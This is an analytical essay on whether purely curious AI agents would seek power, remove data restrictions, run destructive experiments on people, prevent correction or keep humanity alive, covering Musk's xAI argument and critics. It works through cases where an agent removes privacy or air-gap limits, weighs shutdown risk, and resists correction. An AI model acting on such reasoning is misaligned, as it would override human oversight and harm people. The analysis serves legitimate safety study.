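A knowledge-seeker does not fit the theorem's assumptions. It may gain 1 bit the first time it reads a page and nothing the second time. No fixed reward for being at that page can represent this, because the gain depends on the agent's whole history. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its world, which would leave a knowledge-seeker little to find out.

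We can get around the first problem by counting the agent's whole history as part of its state, as Lidayan and colleagues did in their analysis of exploration bonuses. The agent is then in a different state when it rereads a page than when it first read it, so the two readings can have different rewards. The number of states is huge but finite if the agent has a limited number of steps. The result about average reward doesn't help with an agent that lives forever. If the agent's prior has finite entropy, its total expected gain is bounded, so its average gain per step falls towards zero whatever it does. A policy that learns everything therefore has the same average as one that learns nothing.

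The word "most" in the theorem also makes it hard to apply to a knowledge-seeking agent. The theorem describes what most reward functions favour when rewards are shuffled among the agent's histories. Some of these functions reward the agent for reading a page it has already memorised, so they don't reward learning. The knowledge-seeker has one particular reward function, which could belong to the minority that the theorem doesn't describe.

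The answer can even depend on what we include in the history. Suppose an agent takes three steps, with two actions available at each. Its first action either leaves its camera on or switches it off for good. If the camera is on, the next two actions produce one of four different series of pictures. If it is off, the agent sees a blank screen. When utility depends only on what the agent sees, there are five possible histories, and leaving the camera on leads to the best one in four fifths of the shuffled versions. When utility can also depend on the actions themselves, there are four histories on each side, because the agent still takes two more actions after switching the camera off. Switching it off then leads to the best history in exactly half of the shuffled versions.

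A KL agent doesn't need this kind of counting. Its beliefs depend on both its actions and its observations, but it learns nothing in the last two steps of any of the four histories with the blank screen. It leaves the camera on if it expects to learn more from the pictures.

The counting argument does work if we shuffle the unknowns instead of the rewards. Suppose there is one sealed room on the left and three on the right, and the rooms contain 4, 3, 2 and 1 unknown bits in some order. The agent knows how many bits each room holds, but it can go only one way and open only one room. The room with 4 bits is on the right in three quarters of the possible arrangements, so the agent goes right in most of them. If it can open every room on the side it chooses, it always goes right. Wider access helps on average when the unknowns could be anywhere, but an agent that already knows everything about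 the rooms on the right has no reason to go there.

### From useful to sought at any cost

Several philosophers accept that power is useful for many aims but doubt that agents will therefore pursue it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes three claims. The first is that things such as power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The third, which underlies fears of a catastrophe, is that these agents would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

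A pure knowledge-seeker has no such competing values, so this objection is much weaker against it than against an agent with many aims. If robbing a bank were the best way to pay for a telescope, nothing in its utility function would count against the robbery. This is only true of the ideal agent, however. A robot with a curiosity bonus also has an outside task, and training may have given it other aims.

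Thorstad's question about degree remains even for an agent with a single aim. Suppose an agent reads one bit per step, and each new instrument takes 20 steps to build and multiplies the reading rate by five. With 100 steps, no discounting and unlimited unknowns, the agent reads 400 bits with one instrument, 1,500 with two, 5,000 with three and 12,500 with four, so it spends 80 steps building four. If there are only 400 unknown bits, one instrument is enough to read them all, and if there are 60, the agent needs none. In practice, each new instrument would probably be harder to build and increase the rate by less than the last, which would also limit how many were worth building. Depending on the circumstances, an agent driven to learn can gather no resources at all or spend almost all its time gathering them.

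Thorstad also objects that many of the theorems don't show what their supporters need. Some show that agents keep their options open or avoid shutdown, but not that they seek power over people. The theorems also assume very little about the designers, although we need to know how agents will behave when people have tried to design them well. Some of the threats they describe may have simple technical fixes. Many of the agents in these models have no moral understanding or motivation, so the results may not extend to agents that have them.

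Some of these objections matter less for a knowledge-seeker. Its designer has chosen its aim, so we can calculate what it would do, as in the instrument example, instead of averaging over all possible aims. It has no moral motivation by definition, so restricting the theorems to agents without moral motivation does not exclude it. The objection that technical fixes are possible is more relevant, since a shorter horizon is enough to remove the incentive to build the instrument.

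Another of Thorstad's objections, which he calls the wise fool problem, applies more directly to curious agents that people have built. The theorems treat agents as clever enough to overcome human resistance but model them as simple reward-maximisers. He points out that an agent may not learn to pursue the function it was rewarded for in training. A network trained on a curiosity reward might learn habits that produced surprises in training, such as dodging enemies in a game, without planning how to learn more. It could then fail to build a useful instrument that an ideal knowledge-seeker with the same reward would build.

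There is also a reply to the objection that the leading theorems assume agents behave optimally. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli examined ways of making decisions that ranged from optimal to random, including some informed by learning. They found that many are retargetable, meaning roughly that changing the agent's goal or settings can redirect its choices towards different outcomes, and proved that this is enough to produce a tendency to seek power. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner adds that a larger share of the possible settings leads to power-seeking as the power at stake increases. These results weaken the objection, but they still describe most settings rather than the one a designer would choose.

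Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines an informal argument that badly aligned agents would seek power. He accepts that designers may reward the wrong thing and that agents may learn the wrong goal, but doubts that the errors would be large enough to cause a catastrophe. As an illustration, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds.

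The exchange shows that a language model can recognise why such a plan is wrong, but not how an agent with the power to carry it out would behave. Turner's dissertation answers a similar objection by arguing that a machine may know what people want without being motivated to do it. The example is also weak evidence about what a pure knowledge-seeker would do, because GPT-4o learned from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas a pure knowledge-seeker has the sort of simple, fixed aim that Thorstad thinks advanced systems need not have.

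### Do agents pursue power by default?

Two papers reach different conclusions about agents whose final aims are unknown. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that an instrumentally rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to leave less to chance and to preserve those desires. Thorstad describes a further tendency to keep options open, and emphasises that these tendencies do not include seeking power.

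Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies that the claim about power is at least partly true. He models choices as a tree of decisions and chance events and assumes the agent maximises its expected utility. To represent ignorance about the agent's aims, he assigns utilities to the final outcomes at random, without favouring any outcome over another. He shows that power, on several definitions, is a convergent instrumental goal to different degrees.

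However, Tarsney also proves that we often cannot use power to predict what an agent will do, because many pairs of options cannot be ranked by power. For example, an agent might have to choose between a telescope and a submarine. Each allows it to do things the other does not, so we cannot say which it would choose without knowing something about its aims. Tarsney argues that predictions based on power become more reliable when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would help with almost any aim.

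Even if we know that an agent's final aim is knowledge, we may not know what it is uncertain about, which affects the resources it would choose. It would choose a telescope if most of its unknowns were in the sky, or a submarine if most were in the sea. If it could have both without giving anything up, it would never expect to learn less than with only one, but it might not expect to learn more. Near-absolute power would therefore be worth little to an agent with only 60 bits left to learn, all of them available on a nearby shelf.

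A more basic objection, from Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, is that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. This is easy to define for an ideal KL agent, where an action promotes the goal if it increases the number of bits the agent expects to learn within its horizon. It is harder to define for a machine that people merely describe as curious, because they may not have decided whether its goal is to find facts, explanations or new experiences.

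### What have experiments tested?

None of the experiments with curious agents described so far, including Aslanides's mazes and the games of Burda and colleagues, tested whether a purely curious agent gathers resources in order to learn more. The closest evidence comes from Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent with a random network bonus rarely saved the keys it would need later. But that agent was also trying to earn points, so its failure to save keys is weak evidence of what a purely curious agent would do.

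*MISR* (2024) tests how language-model agents seek knowledge and describes knowledge-seeking as a possible component of power-seeking. In one task, the agent searches an unfamiliar computer system to answer questions about it. In another, it explores the system freely. The researchers vary how much information the prompt gives about the system. But these agents follow instructions, and the tests measure how well they gather and combine information, not whether they acquire resources to help them learn.

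Researchers could test the instrument example directly by giving an agent rewarded only for information gain a tool that takes many steps to build, then varying the agent's horizon and the number of things left to learn. An ideal KL agent without discounting would build the tool when it had plenty of time and more unknowns than it could explore without the tool. Adding a source of noise would show whether the agent was seeking information or only surprise.

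An agent that did not build the tool might have failed to discover what it was for. Aslanides's planner, for example, planned only six steps ahead, so it could not account for the benefit of a tool that took 20 steps to build. Crafting games, in which players collect materials to make tools, would suit this test. Some researchers may already have run curious agents in them without an outside reward.

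## Would it try to control what it observes?

An agent can change what it observes in ways other than building an instrument. For example, a robot that watches a street through a dirty window could stick a photograph over its camera, which would replace the real view with a false one. It could wash the window to see the real view more clearly. It could also go outside and lift a paving stone, which would change the street itself and reveal something the robot could never have seen from the window.

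These are all ways to control observations, but a robot that seeks information gain has no more reason to use the photograph than to use a delusion box. Washing the window and lifting the stone can both teach it something about the street.

### Clearing the view

Suppose every reading gives an agent 1 bit, but a filter hides half of the readings at random. With ten steps left, the agent can take ten readings and learn 5 bits on average. If it first spends two steps removing the filter, it can take eight clear readings and learn 8 bits. With T steps left, the choice is between T/2 bits and T − 2 bits, so the agent removes the filter if T is greater than 4. If the supply of readings is endless and each step of delay multiplies their value by γ, the agent removes the filter if γ² is greater than 1/2, or γ greater than about 0.71, so even a fairly impatient agent would remove it.

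Processing cannot add information, which is why the delusion box is useless to a KL agent. The same rule applies to a filter, so a KL agent that could remove one without giving up any readings would never expect to learn less by doing so. This is true whether the filter hides readings or corrupts them. If it swapped 0 and 1 in 10 percent of readings, ten readings of different unknown bits would give 5.31 bits in total, still less than the 8 bits from eight clear readings.

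An agent with plenty of time could tolerate a filter that hides readings at random. If there were 20 unknown bits, it could keep trying until it had read them all. But if the filter always hid the same ten, the agent could learn only the other ten by waiting, and removing the filter would double the number of bits it could learn.

Many of the limits people place on data are permanent in this way. For example, a hospital keeps patients' records private, or a laboratory cuts a computer system off from the internet. A knowledge-seeker's utility function doesn't include the reasons for these limits, so the agent has the same motive to remove them as to wash a dirty window that blocks its view.

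The agent might still respect a limit that people enforced. If removing the filter carried a risk p of immediate and permanent shutdown, the agent would expect to learn 8(1 − p) bits, so a risk above 37.5 percent would deter it. If it were sure that people would remove the filter on request, and this took three steps, it could learn 7 bits safely. It would then ask rather than act alone if p was above 12.5 percent. If it expected them to refuse, it would gain nothing by asking.

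*The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, describes how AI agents being tested entered an outside company's systems in July 2026. It reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, judged in August that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. They sought this information for a task, so the incident is not evidence of a drive to learn.

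### Experiments that damage their subject

An agent can't answer every question by watching, even if it sees everything accurately. Suppose it notices that lakes with many pike have clear water. The pike may keep the water clear by eating the fish that stir up mud, or they may thrive in clear water because they can see their prey. If both hypotheses predict the same numbers of fish and the same clarity, watching more lakes gives no information gain. Removing every pike from one lake would show which is true, and if the agent considered them equally likely, it would learn 1 bit.

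The agent could run the same test in a tank. Suppose the lake experiment takes one step, the tank experiment takes three, and the agent can learn 1 bit per step elsewhere. Using the tank would then mean learning 2 fewer bits elsewhere. The agent would choose the tank only if it expected damage to the lake to reduce its later learning by more than 2 bits, because its calculation includes the lake only as a source of information.

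The same reasoning applies to experiments on people, such as finding the fatal dose of a drug. A medical researcher would refuse to test this directly, whatever the test might reveal. An ideal knowledge-seeker would count the deaths only as a loss of future information. If an ethics committee prohibited the experiment, the agent would treat the ban as another obstacle to getting an answer. At most, it would postpone a destructive test until it had learned what it could from the unharmed subject.

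Curious game-playing agents also change their surroundings. Burda and colleagues' agent, for example, knocked out bricks in Breakout. But that agent sought prediction errors, and the damage didn't last because the game restored the wall.

### Learning the rules or learning the score

Whether an agent has a reason to disturb its environment also depends on what it is trying to learn. The KL agent tries to learn which of its hypotheses describes its world. An agent could instead be rewarded for learning the world's current state, and Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested such an agent in *Information is Power*. Its reward is the divergence between its belief about the current state after an observation and its forecast of that state beforehand.

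Suppose an agent knows that a die in a cup is fair. A roll teaches it nothing about how the die works, so a KL agent ignores the roll. An agent rewarded for learning which side is up, however, gains log₂ 6, or about 2.58, bits. It can then shake the cup and gain another 2.58 bits, and it can do this forever. When an observation completely reveals the state s, the divergence of the new belief from the old one is −log₂ p(s), where p(s) is the probability the agent had forecast for s. This is the Shannon agent's utility for that observation, so an agent rewarded for learning the current state can get stuck on noise, even though its reward is a genuine information gain.

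Such an agent has a reason to create disorder. Rhinehart and colleagues point out that it may cause chaotic events whose results it only partly understands. It gains more information than by standing still but ends up less certain about its surroundings.

In the experiments, the agent did not need to create disorder, because the worlds already contained plenty. One world had an empty room and a room with moving particles. The agent could see only a small area around itself and could permanently stop any particle in view. It found the particles and watched them, but did not stop them. In an arena from the game Doom, where monsters approached from all sides, the agent turned until a monster was close, then kept swinging the camera back and forth around the monster.

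Another agent received rewards both for information and for keeping its surroundings stable. In a room with a bouncing box, it could freeze the box, but it tended to trap the box between itself and a wall instead, where the box kept bouncing back and forth. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that the agent left the box some movement because this gave it more information. If so, the agent was controlling the box to keep getting information from it. This explanation remains a guess, because they trained each agent only three times and some of this agent's runs went badly.

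### Agents that seek predictability

Some researchers have turned curiosity around and rewarded agents for avoiding surprise. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, give the agent a model of the states it has visited so far in the current episode. The reward for reaching a state s is

r = log p(s)

where p(s) is the probability that the model gives to s. With logarithms to base 2, a state with a probability of 1/2 earns −1, and one with a probability of 1/100 earns −6.6. The agent therefore does best if it keeps returning to familiar states.

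Keeping observations predictable takes skill in a world that changes by itself. In Tetris, new blocks keep falling and the board fills up unless the player clears complete rows. The surprise-minimising agent learned to play almost perfectly without any reward for clearing rows or staying alive. Agents with the 2017 curiosity reward or the random network bonus stacked the blocks in ever more varied patterns, and their scores got worse. On a simulated cliff, the surprise-minimising agent learned to brace a human-like robot against the ground, while the novelty-seeking agents made it jump off. Curious agents did avoid death in Atari games, where dying returned them to a familiar start. A novelty reward therefore seems to favour safety only when the dangerous option leads to something familiar.

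Minimising surprise can also require some exploration. In a simulated haunted house with pursuing enemies, the agent could reach a safe room through doors that changed position in every episode. It explored enough to find the room only when it was given a bonus for exploring. It then learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise at first for much less later. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that in a world where nothing happens unless the agent acts, it may minimise surprise trivially, for example by doing nothing.

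Such an agent can try to keep people's behaviour stable. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) adds the surprise-minimising reward to the usual reward of an agent that influences people's energy use. The added reward is higher when people's habits change less from day to day.

### The dark room

The trivial solution also comes up in a debate about the brain. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things act to minimise surprise. Critics ask why animals don't then find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

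Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model of the world, which includes expectations about the agent itself. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the entropy of an agent's states from their surprise under a particular model. Natural selection has given animals models in which dehydration and low blood sugar are improbable, so a room without food or water soon becomes very surprising. Suppose a person's model gives darkness a probability of 1 percent during waking hours. Each dark hour then carries 6.6 bits of surprise, even if little happens in it, while each light hour carries about 0.01 bits. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might well expect to spend long periods in the dark.

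To explain why animals leave the room, this reply builds their preferences into their expectations. An artificial agent has no such expectations unless a designer supplies them. The SMiRL agent forms its expectations from its own recent experience, so after enough time in a dark room, it expects darkness. Berseth and colleagues show how a designer could change this by using pictures as a goal. When they started the Tetris agent's model with pictures of a particular arrangement of blocks, such as a checkerboard, the agent tried to recreate that arrangement.

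The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeated the objection, arguing that the purpose of perception and action can't be only to reduce surprise. A review of the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* answers him as Friston did, and adds that we have to work out case by case what each species and individual is minimising. This makes the theory harder to test. If we can explain any behaviour by assuming that the animal expected to behave that way, the theory predicts nothing until we measure those expectations independently. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room problem as several related concerns, including whether the theory has any substantial empirical content when it covers very general domains.

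The dark room was a problem for the artificial agents. In the two-room world of Rhinehart and colleagues, the agent that minimised the surprise of its observations often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving. Their own agent aims at stable beliefs about the whole world, including the parts it cannot see. Suppose a particle wanders at random among four places. If the agent watches, its belief about the particle's location moves from place to place. If it hides, that belief spreads over all four. In both cases, its average belief over time covers the four places evenly and has an entropy of 2 bits. If the agent finds and stops the particle, the entropy falls towards zero. The agent trained on an approximation of this aim did find and stop the particles, and in the Doom arena it reliably shot the monsters.

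In these worlds, the agent that sought stable beliefs took far more control than the one that sought information. Rhinehart and colleagues give the example of an agent of the first kind that would look for a goat and then fence it in. They warn that without safeguards such an agent might learn to trap or destroy living things, unless it estimated that cooperating would reduce its uncertainty more. A KL agent that already knew how the particles moved would neither watch them nor stop them, because it would learn nothing from their random movements.

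### Empowerment

An agent can also seek control directly. In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure they called empowerment, which is the most information that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

where A is the agent's action or series of actions, S′ is what it observes afterwards, I is the mutual information between them, and p(a) is a way of choosing actions at random. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of a channel. Here the agent is both the sender and the receiver, and the world is the channel between them. As *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes, an agent whose actions do nothing has an empowerment of zero, and one that can bring about any of N distinguishable states at will has log₂ N bits.

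The table compares empowerment with the rewards of the Shannon and KL agents for three devices. The first is a window that the agent cannot affect. Behind it is one of eight equally likely colours, which never changes. The second is a button that shows one of eight colours at random when pressed and a blank screen otherwise. The third is a set of eight buttons, each of which always shows its own colour. The agent knows how every device works.

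| Device | Shannon: most entropy (bits) | KL: most expected information gain (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Random button | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Eight buttons | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The random button, like the remote-controlled television, has an empowerment of only 1 bit because the agent controls whether a colour appears but not which one. The window and the eight buttons show that an agent may learn a great deal about something it cannot influence, or have full control over something it already understands.

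A delusion box gives an agent the same power as the eight buttons. If the agent's camera registers eight colours and the box can show any of them, the agent's empowerment is 3 bits, the most that this camera allows. Empowerment measures influence over observations, whether or not anything changes in the outside world. An agent that maximised it would therefore have a reason to obtain the box and keep it within reach. The agent need not use the box, because empowerment depends on what an agent could do. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, explains that the choice of actions that defines the maximum generally differs from how the agent actually behaves.

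Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, calculated empowerment for a pole hinged to the top of a cart, measuring how much an agent could affect the pole's final angle with ten pushes of the cart, each to the left or right. If the pole leans too far, it falls whatever the agent does, so the agent's empowerment is zero. An agent that always chose the push leading to higher empowerment kept the pole balanced, although nobody had given it that goal.

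Klyubin and colleagues also used empowerment to design sensors. They used simulated evolution to arrange an agent's detectors around it so as to maximise the influence it could perceive over the next four moves. Near the source of a signal, the best arrangement was a cluster that showed roughly where the agent was relative to the source. At 12 or more cells away, it was an arc that showed only the direction of the source. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore has a reason to improve its observation channel too, but only where this shows it more of its own effects.

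Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, gave agents a small world of blocks that they could pick up, place and destroy. Before each move, the program tried 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions from each possible next state and counted the different places the agent could reach. Agents that could climb one block at a time dug holes and built staircases. Agents that could fly removed blocks in their way. When a stream of lava divided the world, the agents usually built a bridge across it. When lava spread across the ground, they built small islands, dug caves with sealed roofs, or stopped it with dams and trenches.

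In about 50 trials with the spreading lava, none of the agents died, though they received no penalty for dying. A dead agent can't affect anything, so its empowerment is zero. But the program gave each agent a complete and correct model of its world, so the agents could predict which moves would kill them. A KL agent with that model would have had nothing to learn and no reason to build anything or stay alive.

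The changes suited the agents that made them. In a typical run, the world that a climbing agent had rebuilt gave it more empowerment than it would have given a flying agent. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies the measure to people, and calculates how much influence a person could have when a robot behaves in a particular way. Someone with four possible actions at each of ten steps could have at most 20 bits of empowerment, and would have less if a robot locked them in a room.

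Seeking empowerment does not always lead to control in practice. Rhinehart and colleagues also trained an agent on an estimate of empowerment computed from camera images. It looked at the moving objects slightly more often than a randomly acting agent in two of their worlds, but it did not learn to control them in any. The agent in the block world had a perfect model and this one had only an estimate, so the failure may come from the estimate rather than the aim.

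An agent can also gain control without aiming for it. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent could have from the control it believes it has, and reports that believed control increases as a free-energy-minimising agent explores. Some of that increase may come from discovering control the agent already had. A knowledge-seeker that finds out what every lever does would become more capable in the same way. It would then have a reason to pull the levers only if this helped it learn something else.

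## Would a maximally curious AI want to keep people around?

Elon Musk has argued that a curious AI would be safe because people are among the things it could study. In April 2023 he announced plans for an AI that would try to understand the nature of the universe. He said in an interview, quoted in the Inquirer's *Elon Musk says he will start ‘TruthGPT’ AI*, that it would be unlikely to annihilate humans because they are an interesting part of the universe. When he presented his new company, xAI, that July, he called for an AI that was "maximally curious". Fortune (2023) reported that he thought humanity was probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together. According to NBC San Diego, he preferred this approach to programming morality into a machine because someone would have to decide whose morality to program.

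Musk gave a fuller version of the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He argued that an AI has to be curious and has to exist to understand the universe, so it will want intelligence to spread and to last. It also has to seek the truth, because a deluded machine would only think that it understood. It would want to know, among other things, where humanity will go. If it eliminated people, it would lose that information and gain only a few more robots or solar cells. Musk said these conclusions were probable, not certain. He also said that humans could not stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are, and that understanding the universe was the best goal he could think of for an AI.

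The work on ideal agents supports several of these steps, since a KL agent has no reason to delude itself and often has reasons to survive and gather resources. Ring and Orseau recommended a knowledge-seeker as a basis for general intelligence, but they did so because it resists self-deception, not because of its effect on people. None of these results implies that the agent would keep people alive. That depends on how much it could still learn from them and what else it could do with the same resources.

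### Who would do the understanding?

In 2023, xAI's website gave the company's goal as understanding "the true nature of the universe", Dezeen reported. A copy of the site from April 2026 shortens this to *Understand the Universe* and adds that xAI builds AI to advance human comprehension and capabilities. By then Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, owned xAI. In its 2026 share prospectus, SpaceX calls xAI's chatbot Grok a truth-seeking model, built on Musk's mission "to enable humanity to understand the universe". The merger announcement, quoted in Fortune (2026), instead has the machine do the understanding, with the stated aim of making "a sentient sun to understand the Universe".

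These wordings describe two different aims. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the aim requires humans if they are the ones meant to understand the universe, but not if any mind will do. Musk's argument to Patel is about the second aim, because in it the AI is the one that wants to know things. The first aim protects people better, but not very well, since a machine could satisfy it by keeping a small number of well-taught humans.

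Truth-seeking is also different from curiosity. SpaceX defines truth-seeking as the relentless pursuit of what is objectively true, grounded in evidence and logic. A chatbot could answer questions very accurately without wanting to find out anything that nobody had asked about. In a video quoted in The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity*, Musk calls both the maximally curious AI and the maximally truth-seeking AI the safest, but his argument that an AI would keep people around depends on its being curious.

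### More interesting than what?

Musk compares people with rocks, but an agent that maximises what it learns would compare them with the best other use of the same matter and energy. Patel asked him why an AI should find humans more interesting than whatever it could turn them into. Musk answered that many identical robots would be less interesting than people, and Patel replied that the AI could make a million different varieties. Mowshowitz makes the same objection, which seems hard to answer, because a machine that values variety can build it.

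Musk has a stronger argument when he says that keeping people around would take very few resources. They occupy one planet, and clearing it would add almost nothing to what a civilisation spread over many stars could build. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI devoted to truth would kill people, because it could produce more truths with the resources that keep humans healthy, happy and free.

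The disagreement depends on whether a knowledge-seeker would keep learning less from people over time. Suppose it would learn 8 bits from them in the first year, and this yearly amount would halve every century as they became more predictable. Suppose also that clearing the Earth for machines would let it learn 1 extra bit a year about something else. It would keep people for 300 years and then clear the Earth. If clearing the Earth gained it only a thousandth as much, as Musk's point about how little it would give up by keeping people suggests, it would wait about 1,300 years. The smaller gain delays the decision for a long time but does not change it, as long as the yield from people keeps falling.

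Musk hopes that a curious AI would keep learning from people, because humanity would keep developing. A KL agent would do so only while new developments revealed something about how its world works. If it already knew the odds of every turn history might take, seeing which one happened would teach it no more than rolling a die it knows to be fair. An agent rewarded for learning the current state of the world would keep gaining from human history, but it would also gain from dice. It would have a reason to provoke people, just as it would have a reason to keep rolling the dice.

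A Bayesian agent can learn only a limited amount from any one world, including from its people and from whatever the extra machines would study. If the agent had learned all it could from both, it would have no reason to clear the Earth or to look after it.

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts that a curious AI would need living people even while it was still studying them. He suggests that it might dissect a few thousand humans, learn the basic principles and then run simulations, in which the people could be as crude as the citizens of a city-building game. The formal theory supports his doubt, because an ideal agent has unlimited computing power. Once it knew how people work and what state they were in, it could calculate everything about their future except the effects of chance.

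A real machine could not simulate billions of people exactly, because that would take a huge amount of computing. Real people need none of that computing, so a machine that wanted the details would have some reason to leave them alive. One that wanted only general principles might be content with Alexander's crude simulations.

### Interesting subjects are not always well treated

Alexander objects that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies seldom fare well. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing, or let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. Even if it began by studying flourishing, it would eventually learn a lot about it and want to study something else. His example is scientists who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, found out what happened, and went back to measuring how long rats struggle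 before they drown.

Patel pointed out that humans, in trying to understand the universe, have not expanded chimpanzees' territory. Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but chose to set up protected zones for them. This is a fair example of a more intelligent species sparing a less intelligent one, but it is poor evidence that curiosity was the cause. People who protect chimpanzees usually also feel sympathy for them, and people acting on curiosity alone have put chimpanzees in laboratories.

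A pure knowledge-seeker has nothing like sympathy in its utility function, and harm to people would matter to it only because it might reduce what it could learn later. So Musk's argument, where it works, gives people reason to expect survival for a time, but not the "age of plenty" he has described as his goal.

The mistake would also be hard to correct. Alexander points out that if Musk built an AI that followed orders, he could order it to be maximally curious and say "Stop!" if it began to vivisect people. If he built curiosity in from the start, he would lose that option. The earlier analysis of shutdown supports this, because a knowledge-seeker has a reason to prevent any correction that would make it learn less. Alexander appreciates that Musk does not want to be a dictator with an obedient superintelligence, but he thinks Musk would still be deciding the AI's goal and would be unable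 to change it later.

### Could developers give an AI this aim?

All these objections assume that the AI is curious in the intended sense, but Alexander doubts that anyone could make it so. Reinforcement learning rewards behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour in training. An AI that explored Mayan ruins and sent probes to the moons of Neptune would pass any test of curiosity. But its aim might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and once it was powerful enough, it could achieve that by emptying the solar system. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about Musk's question of where humanity will go, because the question is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

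The formal definitions help to sort these cases. An agent rewarded for certainty has a reason to remove whatever makes the world hard to predict. Rhinehart and colleagues' agent did this on a small scale when it stopped the moving particles. A KL agent would gain nothing by emptying the solar system to make it predictable, because it earns utility from learning, not from being certain. Alexander also suggests that an AI drawn to complexity might replace humans with random noise. He suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity can be satisfied extremely well by something boring. Noise does this for a Shannon agent but not for a KL agent. Even so, nobody has shown that people would value whatever satisfies a KL agent best.

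Even with a correct definition, training might not produce an AI that follows it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Grok as evidence that developers cannot engineer exact desires into an AI. In 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said he had tried and failed to fix the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions that precede a user's message, and complained that the fault lay in the underlying model. He also said Grok had been too eager to please. xAI eventually had to tell Grok not to look up what Musk, the company or Grok itself had said on controversial topics.

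The episode is good evidence that an instruction can have unintended effects. It is weaker evidence about curiosity, because the instruction concerned which claims Grok could make, not what it should try to find out. The agents that watched a noisy television don't settle the matter either, because the measure used to reward them was faulty. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that training could produce the wrong aim even when the measure is right. To test for this, researchers would have to reward a capable model for real information gain and then observe it in situations unlike its training.

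Musk replied to Patel that engineers should build "debuggers" that trace an AI's mistakes or attempts at deception back to their origin in training, down to single neurons if necessary. He also expects future training to test an AI's designs against physics, a test that can't be faked. Patel objected that an AI could get the physics right and still lie to people about what it had done. A working rocket engine would show that the AI that designed it understood engines, but wouldn't reveal the AI's other goals.

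Alexander grants that instilling an aim in an AI is no harder for xAI than for other developers. That difficulty also weakens both his forecast and Musk's. If nobody can build a maximally curious AI, then trying to build one gives no reason to expect an AI that protects humans or one that dissects them, and the theorems about knowledge-seekers describe a machine that will not exist.

### Would the curiosity last?

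Even if a developer did succeed, a more capable version of the machine might still discard its curiosity. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the function of curiosity from the emotion that drives humans to investigate. Any effective agent has to investigate things it does not understand, but it can choose what to investigate by calculating the value of information.

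Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could calculate what is worth investigating and still make discoveries whose benefits nobody could foresee, such as treasure found by idly poking at an odd patch of soil. It could study past cases in which idle poking led to something useful and adopt a policy based on them. For example, it might always investigate a strange squawk in the bathroom, but investigate odd soil only when doing so took little effort. They add that human curiosity is a poor guide to useful knowledge, since the mathematics of lightning bores many students although it is far more useful than stories about Thor. An AI that started with a curiosity drive might therefore replace it with something more efficient. They consider calculation the most likely outcome but not guaranteed, and they allow that an AI rewarded early for exploring could develop instincts of its own.

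A calculating machine would stop investigating when the answers no longer helped it get what it wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that wants only tasty cheesecake. It might use up a galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then make the best one in all the other galaxies until the end of time. If it studied people at all, it would do so only while the results improved the cheesecake.

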